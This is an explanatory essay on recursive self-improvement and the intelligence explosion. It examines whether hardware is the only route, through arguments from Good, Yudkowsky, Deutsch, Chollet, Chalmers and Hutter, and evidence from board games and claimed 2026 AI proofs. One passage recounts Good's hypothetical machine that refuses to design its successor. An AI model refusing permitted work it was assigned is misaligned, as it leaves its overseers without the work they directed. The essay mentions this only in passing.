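# Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion: is better hardware the only route?

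## The question and the ideas behind it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to design better AI systems, which then help to design even better ones. The process may be slow, and it may eventually stop. If it sped up enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less.

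An AI system's abilities depend on both its chips and its software, meaning the algorithms, data, code and training methods that put those chips to use. A loop of self-improvement could in principle run through either, and the route affects how fast it could go. Improved software can be used for further research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, while new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could therefore happen in existing data centres. Some people, for two quite different reasons, think that only better hardware could drive an explosion.

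### Good's argument

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, dates the first version of the intelligence explosion argument to 1959 and credits it to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs.

The version that later writers quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The argument also requires the design work to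 repeat. Good left this step unstated, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of the subject, spells it out. A first AI builds a second, and the second builds a third. Each is better than its maker at intellectual work in general, so each is also better at building AIs.

Repeated self-improvement could level off instead of exploding, because each machine might improve on its maker by less than its maker had improved on the one before. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's thesis as a question about returns on investment. He asked how much additional thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to gain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Low returns produce what he calls a fizzle, and high returns produce Good's explosion. Returns in between produce a "combustion",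 in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy and no single system gets far ahead of the rest.

Good seems to have had both better designs and more machinery in mind. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined engineers who first match the mind of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to match a human baby's, and then, for a little more money, reach a baby Newton. After educating this machine and explaining to it how it was built, they would have it design a successor that was both larger and "far more economical". Being more economical means getting the same thinking out of less equipment, which takes a better design, whereas a larger machine just has more equipment. In both works, Good also considered a machine that refused to design its replacement, and proposed letting it grow instead, in the 1965 wording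 "by acquiring new equipment". Good wrongly guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978, but the argument does not depend on the date.

### From seed AI to building a successor

Good said little about how a machine would improve itself. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, made the idea more definite with the term "seed AI", meaning an AI designed to improve itself recursively by understanding and modifying itself.

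That paper distinguishes weak from strong self-improvement. Human culture improves itself weakly. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so it accumulates faster and faster, but the brains that do the learning have stayed roughly the same. A seed AI would improve itself strongly, because its improvements would extend to the system making them. Yudkowsky did not present this as an easy way to make an unintelligent program intelligent. At first the AI would do little more than an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster without changing what they do, and human programmers would make nearly all the progress. Later it might do a good share of the work while the programmers still supplied the creativity. After that, people and AI would make the same kinds of improvement, but people would still be better at it. The AI would match its makers only after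 that stage.

The term later narrowed. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *Seed AI*, describes a system that recursively rewrites its own source code "without human intervention". Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, added a demanding test, which is that the system must get better at improving itself. If someone applies a speed-optimising program to its own code, the first pass might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing changes. The program has improved itself but fails the test. Yampolskiy allowed for an "indirect" form in which humans and AI work together, but doubted that ordinary AI research qualified, because the human scientists involved do not get smarter. No working example existed in 2015.

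The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has since widened a good deal, partly because of how engineers now build AI. Today's leading systems are neural networks, very large collections of numbers set by an automatic training process. Neither people nor machines can make such a system much cleverer by editing it line by line. A better system usually requires a new round of training, which people and AI can prepare together. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* accordingly applies the term to every division of labour, from humans doing almost everything to AI doing everything. The paper includes both an AI that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, as well as loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

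On this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, according to Chan and colleagues. The open questions are whether it will accelerate and, if so, through which kind of improvement.

### What an AI could improve

Three of the possible targets are software. The first is the algorithm, the procedure by which a computer gets a result. Someone looking for a word in a thousand-page dictionary can turn the pages one at a time, or can open the book in the middle, see which half holds the word, and keep halving. Halving takes about ten looks, while turning pages takes several hundred. A better algorithm can likewise reach a result in fewer steps on the same hardware. The second target is training data and training methods. An AI could write practice problems for its successor that focus on the tasks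 where such systems usually fail, with answers that a computer can check. The third is the tools around the system, which let the same AI do more work. These might include a search engine, a place to keep notes, or a program that divides a large job among several copies of the AI.

The remaining targets are hardware. An AI could help to design better chips, such as ones that do more computing with the same energy, or help to get more chips of the same design. Building chip factories and power stations is slow, but a single project can buy or rent existing hardware. Yudkowsky noted in 2002 that a project with an important result to show might attract enough money to run its AI on hundreds of times as much computing power.

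These targets give three possible loops. In a software loop, AI improves AI software, and the better software does further research on the same chips. In a chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI, which designs better chips again. In a chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and power supply, which then run more AI and robots. Not everyone would call all of these self-improvement. Yampolskiy excluded a system that only buys more memory of a kind it already has, because this does not make it better at improving itself, though engineering a faster kind of memory would count. His account is nearly the reverse of the view that only hardware matters, since it holds that hardware mostly speeds a system up and that a system needs new algorithms to get better at improving itself.

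Researchers use "compute" to mean the number and speed of the chips available, and an AI company uses it mainly for training, inference and experiments. Training turns data into a working model by repeatedly adjusting the model's numbers until its outputs improve. One training run at a leading company can take three months or more. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Experiments test new ideas. For example, a researcher with a new training method might train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them.

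All three draw on the same chips, and automation links them closely. When AI does the research, the work is done through inference, so halving the compute needed for inference doubles the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

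### Faster, more numerous or better

Much of the dispute about hardware depends on whether a qualitatively better researcher is possible, as distinct from a million copies of a good one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human mind might take.

*Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. It might translate a long novel over lunch, but no better than a competent human would. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A thousand translators can divide an encyclopaedia among themselves and finish it in days, but they are much less help with a mathematical proof in which every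 line depends on the line before. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, describes a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

Quality is the hardest of these to picture, and most attempts rely on comparison with animals. Yudkowsky observed that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, while one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a merely faster human mind "weak superhumanity". To distinguish it from a strong kind, he imagined a dog whose mind runs very fast and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would yield a single human insight. He added that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. The rewiring corresponds to better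 software and the speed, at least in Vinge's picture, to a faster clock.

The distinction also affects what counts as an intelligence explosion. Several recent models treat progress as a fall in the compute needed to do a fixed kind of research work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such models strictly describe a labour explosion, meaning more work of the same quality, and do not model any rise in intelligence itself. Bostrom thought that one might lead to the other in practice, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually create the others, but this requires that a higher quality of mind be possible.

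### Two arguments for hardware

The hardware-only claim holds that better or more numerous chips are the only plausible way for a human-level AI to set off an intelligence explosion. As an argument it runs like this:

1. A human-level general intelligence can already understand anything that any mind can understand.
2. So minds above that level can differ from it only in speed and memory.
3. Speed and memory come only from hardware.
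4. So hardware is the only lever by which such an AI could set off an intelligence explosion.

The idea that human-level intelligence is a ceiling draws on the physicist David Deutsch's argument about universality, which holds that human beings can eventually understand anything, given enough time and enough room for notes. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, takes this argument to mean that there is no qualitative distinction between an AI and a human being. Defenders of the idea can accept Vinge's point that no amount of speed would give a dog human insight, and still hold that human beings have crossed a threshold above which no further gap of that kind exists. If they are right, a seed AI that rewrote its own mind could become quicker and hold more in memory, but it would not reach a deeper kind of understanding.

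In his 1962 essay, Good also considered a ceiling, but a lower one. He allowed that machines might never get beyond work that gifted people would find uninspired, though he thought this unlikely. The hardware-only claim puts the ceiling at full human generality, so an AI could equal any human scientist and still be subject to it.

The premise about speed and memory is instead a claim about engineering, so it needs separate support. Someone could accept that no mind understands more than a human can and still ask whether chips alone determine how fast a mind runs.

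The other argument for hardware makes no assumption about the limits of minds. It is compatible with the existence of better undiscovered algorithms, perhaps enormously better ones. The claim is that hardware limits how fast researchers can find them. Researchers can seldom tell by thought alone whether a change to an AI system will help, so they have to test it, and the tests run on chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory can test only so many ideas a month, however many AI researchers it has to propose them.

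Vinge argued similarly in 1993 that devising the software for a human-level mind would probably involve "lots of false starts and experimentation", so such a mind was unlikely to arrive until computers were substantially more powerful than the brain. This problem is now called the compute bottleneck. Chan and colleagues list it as one of four frictions that could slow a software loop, along with diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

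The two arguments are independent. Even if minds far better than ours are possible, a shortage of chips for experiments could keep self-improving software from finding them. And even if experiments needed very little compute, someone who believes in the ceiling would still say that no amount of research could produce a mind that understands more than a human can.

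## Arguments that human-level intelligence is a ceiling

### Deutsch's argument from universality

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, set out his argument about universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He was answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. If so, other forms of intelligence might understand things that people never could.

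Deutsch's argument starts with universal computers, which can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with enough extra storage could compute the same weather forecast as a supercomputer, but it would finish too late for the forecast to be useful. Human brains are universal too, since a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the steps of any program. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch adds that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to emulate any physical process in as much detail as one likes. That would include whatever happens in an alien or artificial mind, so a human with unlimited time and paper could run any program that such a mind could run.

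Running a program is not the same as understanding, however, and a laptop understands nothing about the weather. Deutsch therefore makes a separate claim that people are "universal explainers". People create explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and Deutsch holds that this process can reach any explanation there is. A blog post, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, quotes him as saying that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". He is more cautious in the book, where he guesses that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer and tentatively assumes that there are no separate levels of universality in between.

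Suppose another mind understands something people do not. If people lack only the speed or memory to understand it, they can make up the difference with computers, or with pencil and paper. If no amount of speed or memory would help, then part of the world is permanently inexplicable to people, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The problem with Deutsch's argument is that a natural explanation might exist and still not fit into a human mind. A chimpanzee who reasoned this way would conclude that quantum theory was magic. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees create no explanations, while people create them without limit, so people have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. But this answer assumes there is only one such threshold, which is disputed.

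### Universal but slow

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, two minds that can understand the same things can differ enormously in what they achieve. Universality implies that a person could eventually finish a trillion steps of arithmetic, but at one step per second, without sleeping, this would take about 32,000 years. A laptop does as many in a few minutes.

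A theory that took 200 years to learn would be within human range on Deutsch's definition, but nobody would live long enough to understand it. Notes only partly make up for limited memory, because a person can follow every line of a long calculation correctly without understanding what it means. Differences in lifespan and memory can therefore determine what a finite mind ever understands.

In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put several objections to Deutsch. Deutsch agreed that brains have limited speed and memory, but said people could always overcome these limits by using whatever technology made a rival mind faster to speed up their own thinking. He also said that if mathematical insight depended on a special part of the brain, an artificial device that sent the same signals could replace it. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily.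 His doubt matters because an intelligence explosion would take months or years. If AI systems did a century of research in a year, that would be an explosion even if people with rebuilt brains could one day catch up.

Patel also pointed out that people already differ. By his figures, 21% to 24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot add up a bank deposit slip. If everyone is a universal explainer, he argued, these people should be able to learn quantum computing or even invent it. Deutsch answered that they could learn it. He said that a few people have damaged brains, but a difficulty that affects so many must lie in software, meaning what people have learned and want to learn. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he does not want it enough to do the work. Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical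 twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests a cause in the brain. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share. This is possible, but he could not say what the trait was, and he conceded that the hardware theory might be true.

Deutsch's argument depends on creativity being all or nothing, so Patel raised the case of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest also deals with an arrangement of trees it has never seen before, but no wolf can tell a story about the chase.

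Deutsch's answers make it hard to use his argument in favour of hardware. In an essay for the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that an exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. If such differences come from the brain's software rather than its hardware, a change of software can make a mind thousands of times as productive. Deutsch also told Patel that it would probably be possible, though highly immoral, to give an ape a fully human intellect by transferring a human mind's program into its brain, even though apes have far less memory. On this view, the difference between an ape and a person is mostly one of software. Anyone who believes in the ceiling has to hold that no similar change in software is possible above the human level.

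### Arguments from computation

When Patel asked what could show him to be wrong, Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his theory is philosophical. He rejects proposed limits on understanding because nobody has explained why they should exist. But he accepts proven limits, such as the existence of mathematical questions that no procedure can settle. The theory of computation has several such limits, and some writers have used them to argue for a ceiling.

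Yampolskiy relies on the difference between P and NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list of names is an example. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. For example, a delivery driver can check that a proposed route through all of the day's stops is shorter than 100 kilometres by adding up the distances, but finding such a route might mean trying a vast number of orders. Finding the shortest route is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are different, no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem.

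Yampolskiy argues that if P and NP are different, some problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and improvements to these will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". Finding the best delivery route is a good test of this claim. Ten stops can be visited in 3.6 million orders, which a computer that tries a billion orders a second gets through in about four milliseconds. Twenty stops would take it 77 years, and a computer a thousand times as fast could manage only 22 stops in the same time. Better software helps far more. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that stores the best way to cover each group of stops instead of working it out again for every route. With their method, the original computer would finish twenty stops in under a second. The problem is still NP-hard, and the work still more than doubles with every added stop, but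 no likely improvement in chips could match this speedup for twenty stops.

Approximate solutions can improve in the same way. A difference between P and NP would rule out a quick method that is exactly right on every case of every size, but a cleverer program could still find routes within 2% of the shortest where an older one came within 10%. The difference would also matter little for typical cases, which are often much easier than the worst ones. A driver's stops, for example, tend to cluster in towns, which a program can exploit. *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a blog post by reggieraye, argues that the limit would bind every possible reasoner, but allows that a superintelligence might have better heuristics, or rules of thumb, than people do. Nearly all practical work on hard problems uses heuristics, so the post concedes most of the case against a ceiling.

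Yampolskiy also describes Matt Mahoney's argument that a self-improving program can gain very little knowledge. Anyone with the first version can recreate the hundredth by letting it improve itself the right number of times. A complete description of the hundredth version therefore needs only the first version and the number 100, and even very large numbers take few digits. By this measure, later versions contain hardly more information than the first. But the measure leaves out the time needed to work things out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, so a complete table of best moves would add almost no information to them, yet it would turn a beginner into a perfect player.

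A short proof by Yampolskiy himself has a similar weakness. He reasons that a system that can build a more intelligent one must already be as capable as the system it builds, since building it counts as a way of solving the problems the new system can solve. By that definition, programmers who lose to their own chess program are as good at chess as the program is, so the definition hides the improvement that the argument is about.

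Jiří Wiedermann, as summarised by Yampolskiy, argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems that no ordinary computer can solve, however long it runs, into levels of increasing difficulty. The best known of these is the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Wiedermann places the upper bound at the second level, written Σ₂. Roughly, this level contains the problems for which a machine could confirm every "yes" answer if it had a reliable source of answers about halting. He does not hold that people can solve everything below the bound.

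Wiedermann also argues that more computing power would not raise the bound. A Turing machine, the simplest sort of theoretical computer, can run for at most 47,176,870 steps if it has five internal states and eventually stops. With six states the maximum has at least thousands of digits, and as states are added it grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. He concludes that future machines will solve the problems people can solve, only faster and more reliably, and that they would need information no computation can supply to solve new kinds of problems.

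His conclusion is close to the ceiling claim, but the bound allows enormous differences between minds. Isaac Newton, a ten-year-old and a machine that could work out all of Newton's physics in an afternoon would all fall below it, because none of them can solve the halting problem. Designing a better AI system doesn't require solving it either.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, proposed a different sort of limit in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is part of a larger system of body, upbringing, tools and culture, so improving a brain on its own achieves little. Yudkowsky responded to the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.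 He aimed only to show that Chollet had failed to rule out an explosion, not to prove that one would happen.

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when one averages over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that this average gives no extra weight to problems with patterns in them, and that the real world is full of patterns. He used coin flips as an example. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads is

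(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the formula gives heads a chance of 151/227, or about two-thirds. It works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a program that always gives heads a 73% chance. A person is more general still. If the flips kept repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, a person would soon predict each one correctly, while the formula would keep giving heads a chance of about one in three. In a world with patterns, some minds are more general than others, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to think that human minds are the most general possible.

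In the essay, Chollet also asked what would happen to a human brain in the body of an octopus. He doubted that it would survive for more than a few days, because human intelligence is specialised for being human. Yudkowsky answered that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, so human specialisation must be much broader. He also expected that people could learn to steer a robot octopus from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

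As evidence about culture, Chollet cited children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that human brains evolved with other people always around and so came to depend on them, much as the brain's visual areas need light in childhood to develop. He argued that an engineer need not build the same dependence into an AI, and pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games.

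Chollet argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, which they mostly do not. Yudkowsky considers the range of human intelligence too narrow to support this conclusion. Even Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times the usual size or ten thousand times as fast, and all human brains share one basic design. Yudkowsky compares the argument to concluding from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees that humans could never reach the Moon.

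Chollet also observed that no individual could build a human-level AI, since the work takes many people and a great store of knowledge, and inferred that no single AI could build a better one. Yudkowsky doubted that combining many minds adds so much ability. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands who coordinated their moves through an online forum. Chollet further argued that science has progressed at a roughly constant pace despite its growing resources, because whenever one part of a system improves, another part holds it back. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially because people work around such obstacles. Chollet's case is strongest on the recent history of science, where Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him and blamed bureaucracy without offering much evidence.

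In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that people can speed up any kind of problem-solving, but he still objected that speeding up one part makes another part the bottleneck. This objection is about which bottlenecks matter and how much, with compute as one candidate, and no longer implies a ceiling on intelligence. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold, whereas giving the researchers of 2017 processors a thousand times as fast would speed it up fivefold at most.

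Chollet's essay does not favour hardware over software. He compared improving a brain to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, and the comparison fits faster chips at least as well as better programs. In a partly sympathetic response, *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, Boaz (2017) argues that simulating a population of average humans, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate scientific discovery even without superior minds.

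### Chalmers and Hutter on what lies above

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a reason to expect minds above the human level. He calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain in software may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. If one of these methods produces a human-level AI, a better version of that method should soon produce something more intelligent.

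Chalmers considers the objection that humans might already be at the limit of possible intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path higher. He finds this implausible but does not claim to refute it. Most versions of the objection require a coincidence, since evolution would have had to stop exactly where the possibilities ran out. Deutsch's version avoids this coincidence because, if there is a threshold beyond which a mind can explain anything, every mind past it has the same range, just as all universal computers can run the same programs. Chalmers's argument works better against the idea that minds with the same range must be equally good at finding explanations.

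Getting slightly above the human level is also not enough for an explosion. Chalmers's argument needs his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis might fail, one generation is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the next gains 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. Even an endless series of generations would then end up only about 21% above the starting point, so there would be a ceiling not far above the human level.

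Chalmers's paper defines AI and the levels above it by comparison with human beings, although a commentary on his talk, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained that he refused to define them. The paper also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the idea of intelligence. This version requires only an ability that helps create systems with more of that ability, such as skill at programming.

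Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which AI systems design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. Either could happen without the other. Marcus Hutter argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if a whole simulated world and everyone in it ran twice as fast, the inhabitants would notice nothing, and it would be odd to call them more intelligent. If only one inhabitant ran twice as fast, that person would have more time to think between events and would probably make better decisions. So speed can improve a mind's decisions, but only if the mind runs faster relative to its surroundings.

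Hutter, a computer scientist, takes seriously the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. A child can learn the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, and greater intelligence would not improve on it. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it would take far too long to calculate, so players can keep improving without ever reaching it. Hutter's formal measure of intelligence averages an agent's success over all the environments that a computer could generate. This measure also has a maximum, but no real computer can attain it.

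At such a limit, Hutter writes, intelligences could differ only in speed and in the information available to them. This is very close to what the ceiling claim requires, but he doubts that people are anywhere near the limit. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms. He sees no good argument that the series ends with us. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Toby Walsh's version of Vinge's fast-thinking dog, in which the dog never beats a decent human at chess.

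Hutter thinks an intelligence explosion in a simulated world with a fixed amount of computing power "seems implausible", even if the inhabitants improve their algorithms. He is surely right that a fixed amount of computing power sets some limit. But he doesn't estimate how far above the human level that limit would be, and a limit that let minds become ten thousand times as productive would still allow an explosion in the ordinary sense of the word.

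### Speed without new chips

Even if the ceiling claim is true, and an AI at the human level can improve only in speed and memory, the hardware-only claim also assumes that speed and memory come only from hardware, which is false. Someone who looks up a word by repeatedly halving the dictionary finds it faster than someone who turns page by page, without understanding anything more. Hutter makes the point generally, counting programs that compute the same answers more efficiently as a way of gaining speed, alongside faster hardware.

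Suppose an AI is exactly as good as a top human scientist and needs 100 units of computing per second to think at human speed. A laboratory whose chips supply 1,000 units per second can run ten copies. One copy then finds a way to do the same thinking with half the operations.

| | Computing supplied per second | Computing needed per copy | Copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
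| After doubling the chips | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| After halving the operations | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

The laboratory gains as much from the new software as it would from doubling its chips. It could also keep ten copies and run each at twice the speed. Software can save memory too. A neural network of 100 billion numbers takes up 200 gigabytes if each number uses two bytes, but only 100 gigabytes if each uses one. Two copies then fit where there was room for one, though they are usually somewhat less accurate.

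The gain can also feed back into research. If the next halving takes as much work as the last, twenty copies will find it in half the time, and forty copies will find the one after that in half the time again. Later halvings may well be harder, and whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder they are. The loop needs no new chips and no mind above the human level, so a ceiling at human-level intelligence would not rule it out. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy expects AI systems that have reached an upper limit of intelligence to keep rewriting themselves, making their programs as small as possible to gain speed.

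A ceiling at human-level intelligence would support the hardware-only claim only if human-level software were already near its most efficient form. Deutsch's argument does not show this, because a universal computer can run both efficient and inefficient programs. The first program to reach the human level is also unlikely to be close to the most efficient one possible, since its builders would have been looking for anything that worked. It could be, though, and finding out how much room there is for improvement requires measurements of brains and past algorithms. If the most efficient program needed 90 units of computing instead of 100, the imaginary laboratory could go from ten researchers to eleven before it had to buy more chips. If the program needed only one unit, the laboratory could reach a thousand researchers through better software alone.

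## Evidence from superhuman performance, brains and physics

Machines already outperform the best people at some kinds of thinking. This does not by itself refute the ceiling claim, which is consistent with machines winning through speed and memory. Useful evidence comes from cases that are hard to explain by speed and memory.

### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Its speed almost completely explains the win. People had supplied the rules it used to judge positions. A person could have applied the same rules by hand, but at one position a second, the analysis for one three-minute move would have taken more than a thousand years.

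AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, fits the description less well. It started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that in 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage came from judging each position better. AlphaZero also ran on special chips and did far more arithmetic per position, which a defender of the ceiling claim could cite, but the arithmetic was useful only because training had produced a network that judged positions well.

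Larger numbers do not always make up for weaker judgement. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Kasparov beat an online crowd even though four world-class players suggested moves for it to vote on. However, voting is a crude way to combine minds.

If people are universal explainers, as Deutsch holds, they should be able to learn what the programs know, and to some extent they can. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters puzzles made from positions in which AlphaZero used ideas rare in human games. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new puzzles of the same kind. But no grandmaster has learned to beat the best programs. A person can understand the idea behind a move and still be unable to find such moves during a game.

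Superhuman results can also hide poor understanding. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. They found that KataGo often failed to detect when a large ring of its own stones was about to be captured. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, used this weakness to win 14 of 15 games. Anyone who thinks only people create explanations can take this as a sign that KataGo never understood Go.

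### The mathematics of late 2026

Solving a famous open problem is a harder test for AI than winning a board game, which has fixed rules and lets a program play millions of practice games. The solution must contain something that no mathematician has thought of. In September 2026, AI solved a problem about the equations of fluid motion. *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, in Scientific American, quotes a mathematician who compared the feat to Deep Blue's win. AI solved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

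Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers thin out, in 1859. A smooth formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs accepted it (*Lean verification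 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits both himself and Claude. He saw how two ideas might combine in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One step needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain so long that Alpöge expected the detail to astonish other mathematicians. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to move 37, a famous, unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. However, an expert guided the work for months, so the proof shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together.

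Speed and memory could explain much of this achievement. The proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a specialist quoted in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Few people could keep so much in mind. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. Yet a person could check each step. At ten seconds a line, the 17 million lines would take one reader about 23 working years. Within five days, other Anthropic staff and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks at the same speed. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that this version also passed every check.

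A proof can be checked line by line without anyone understanding it. The Association for Human Mathematics said in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand this one. In McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard is quoted as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute is withholding its million-dollar prize until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

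If mathematicians come to understand the proof, Deutsch will be right that it was within human reach, but that would not show that people were equally good at finding it.

A second result is harder to explain by memory. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a counterexample, found by an internal Claude model, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. A Hilbert space is a kind of space with lengths and angles, and an operator moves its points according to a fixed linear rule. Rotating a globe, for example, moves most of its points but leaves the axis where it was. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof and passed it through three independent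 checkers.

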